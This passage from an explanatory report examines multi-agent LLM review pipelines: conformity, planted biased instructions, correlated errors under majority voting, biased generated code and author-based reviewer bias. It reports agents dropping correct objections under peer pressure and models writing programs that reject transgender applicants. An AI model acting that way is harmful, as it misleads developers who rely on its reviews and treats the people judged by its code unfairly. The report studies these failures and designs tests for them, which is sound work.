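The models in the four main experiments are now old, and some were small for their time. Later results depend heavily on the model. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected a mistaken consensus in 34.4 per cent of cases and GPT-5 mini in 30.0 per cent, while the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so in only 3.6 per cent. *Towards Simulating Social Influence Dynamics with LLM-based Multi-agents* (2025) found that reasoning models resisted the majority more than other models did.

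*Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) covers more recent models. Researchers planted a biased instruction in an agent that made predictions about people. In one test, an instruction to favour men moved GPT-5.4's bias score to only 0.05, but Gemini 3's to 0.23. When they instead planted an instruction to favour women in an earlier agent that only explained the case, all five models' scores stayed close to zero. So bias doesn't always grow as it passes down a pipeline. But planting a bias tests whether agents resist it, not whether they would develop one themselves, and none of these newer studies repeats the experiments on task assignment or stereotypes. A company would have to test its own agents to know how they behave.

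### What three agreeing reviewers are worth

Suppose three agents review every change and the majority decides. Each is right 80 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

If three reviewers are each right 80 per cent of the time and judge independently, the majority is right 89.6 per cent of the time. If the second and third reviewers copy the first, the majority is right only 80 per cent of the time, and the company has paid for two reviews that did not improve accuracy.

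Copying also makes a unanimous verdict less reliable. Independent reviewers all agree on 52 per cent of changes and are right about 98 per cent of those, while reviewers who copy agree on every change and are right about 80 per cent. A developer who sees three matching verdicts can't tell from them whether the reviewers copied.

Agents built on the same model can make the same mistakes even if they never communicate. If a model always judged the same 80 of every 100 changes correctly and misjudged the other 20, perhaps because it had never learned how receptionists use shared computers, the majority verdict of three separate sessions would still be right only 80 per cent of the time. Real sessions vary more than this, so they probably fall somewhere between identical and independent. If they behaved identically half the time and independently the other half, the majority would be right 84.8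 per cent of the time.

Hiding agents' identities reduces copying, but it doesn't help when the agents all miss the same problem. A different model, or a person who has worked at the front desk, is more likely to detect it.

Majority voting can make a shared bias worse. If three independent reviewers each notice a certain kind of unfair rule 40 per cent of the time, a majority of them will notice it only 35.2 per cent of the time.

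### Social bias in generated code

Unfair rules turn up in code that models write. In *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code*, Rabbi, Ling and colleagues (2026) gave four models 343 small programming tasks, such as deciding whether someone is suited to journalism. Each task listed relevant attributes, like communication skills, alongside sensitive ones, like gender and religion. The researchers then ran each program on imaginary people who were identical except for one sensitive attribute. If the results differed, they counted the program as biased. The paper includes an example of a program that rejects every transgender applicant.

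In the worst case, 60.58 per cent of the programs that ran were biased. The experiment's design probably raises this figure, because a model asked to choose criteria from a list may use items it would not otherwise have used. But company databases also store age and gender alongside other data, so this part of the design is realistic.

The researchers also tested a team of agents with the roles of requirements engineer, architect, developer and tester. The team produced less bias when the early roles correctly defined what the code should consider. Telling every agent to be fair increased bias compared with not mentioning fairness. Rabbi and colleagues suggest that when everyone shares a duty, nobody may carry it out. But telling a single model to act as a fairness-minded programmer also increased bias, which shared duty cannot explain. Perhaps mentioning fairness draws the model's attention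 to gender and religion.

Giving the job to a dedicated agent worked better. Before the developer agent writes anything, this agent lists the attributes that the task requires and treats all others as forbidden. It then checks the code and repairs violations. Bias fell by 65.1 per cent compared with a developer agent alone. Reported correctness also rose, from 75.80 to 83.97 per cent, but leaving out sensitive attributes counts towards the study's correctness score, so the two improvements overlap. The strict rule could also cause mistakes. If the clinic asked for a program to invite patients to bone-density scans and forgot to mention age, the agent might forbid the program from using age, even though it is the most important attribute for that task.

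### Whether AI reviewers favour some authors

In *Gendered Prompting and LLM Code Review*, Janzen, Eroglu and colleagues (2026) had AI reviewers judge 97 programs that men and women had produced with a language model's help. The reviewers approved women's programs 70.6 per cent of the time and men's 62.9 per cent, although tests and automated quality measures showed no significant difference between the two groups' programs. The gap in approval ranged from 2.7 percentage points for Anthropic's models to 16.4 for those from the provider Groq, and only Groq's was statistically significant.

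This gap is in the opposite direction from the penalty that human engineers imposed on women who used AI. But the men and women submitted different programs, so the reviewers may have reacted to something in the code. The 1,067 reviews also covered only 97 programs, so a few unusual programs could account for much of the gap.

A cleaner test keeps the code the same and changes only what the reviewer learns about its author. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) adds comments that imply an expert wrote the code or admit inexperience, such as "I'm new to coding". According to the paper, such an admission may make a model more sceptical of correct code. That would matter to an honest newcomer like Ana, but the comments concern the author's experience, not gender or ethnicity.

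In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) asked models to review research papers after changing the authors' details. The models strongly favoured authors from highly ranked institutions, and several also showed smaller gender effects. The preferences were clearer in the probabilities behind the models' ratings than in the ratings themselves, so counting approvals alone could miss this kind of bias.

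### An experiment on a software team

Most of the experiments on groups used social or political tasks, and the test of hidden identities used exam questions, so applying their results to software teams is an inference. Yang-Smith and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that code review and debugging have received little attention.

A direct test would use real pull requests. Half would contain faults that someone discovered later, and half would be sound, because a reviewer that rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score. The faults should come from past work, since planted errors can be unusually easy to find. Researchers would then vary one condition at a time:

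| Condition | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Agents review alone, or see one another's comments | How often an agent withdraws a correct objection |
| Agents use the same model, or different ones | How often all of them miss the same fault |
| Comments carry the agents' names, or don't | How often an agent changes its verdict, and whether it was right to |
| Identical code appears under different authors' names | Differences in approvals and in the number of objections |

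The comparison between agents alone and in groups follows a suggestion in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), which also warns that agents may behave differently when the stakes are real. Comparing authors' names would need the most data. Detecting a difference between approval rates of 70 and 65 per cent would take roughly 1,400 separate pull requests under each name, or fewer if every pull request appeared under both names.

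Finally, people would decide which changes to merge. Half of these people would see only the agents' final verdicts, and the rest would also see every objection an agent had raised and then dropped. At the clinic, the second group would have seen one dropped objection, about staff accounts staying open for an hour.
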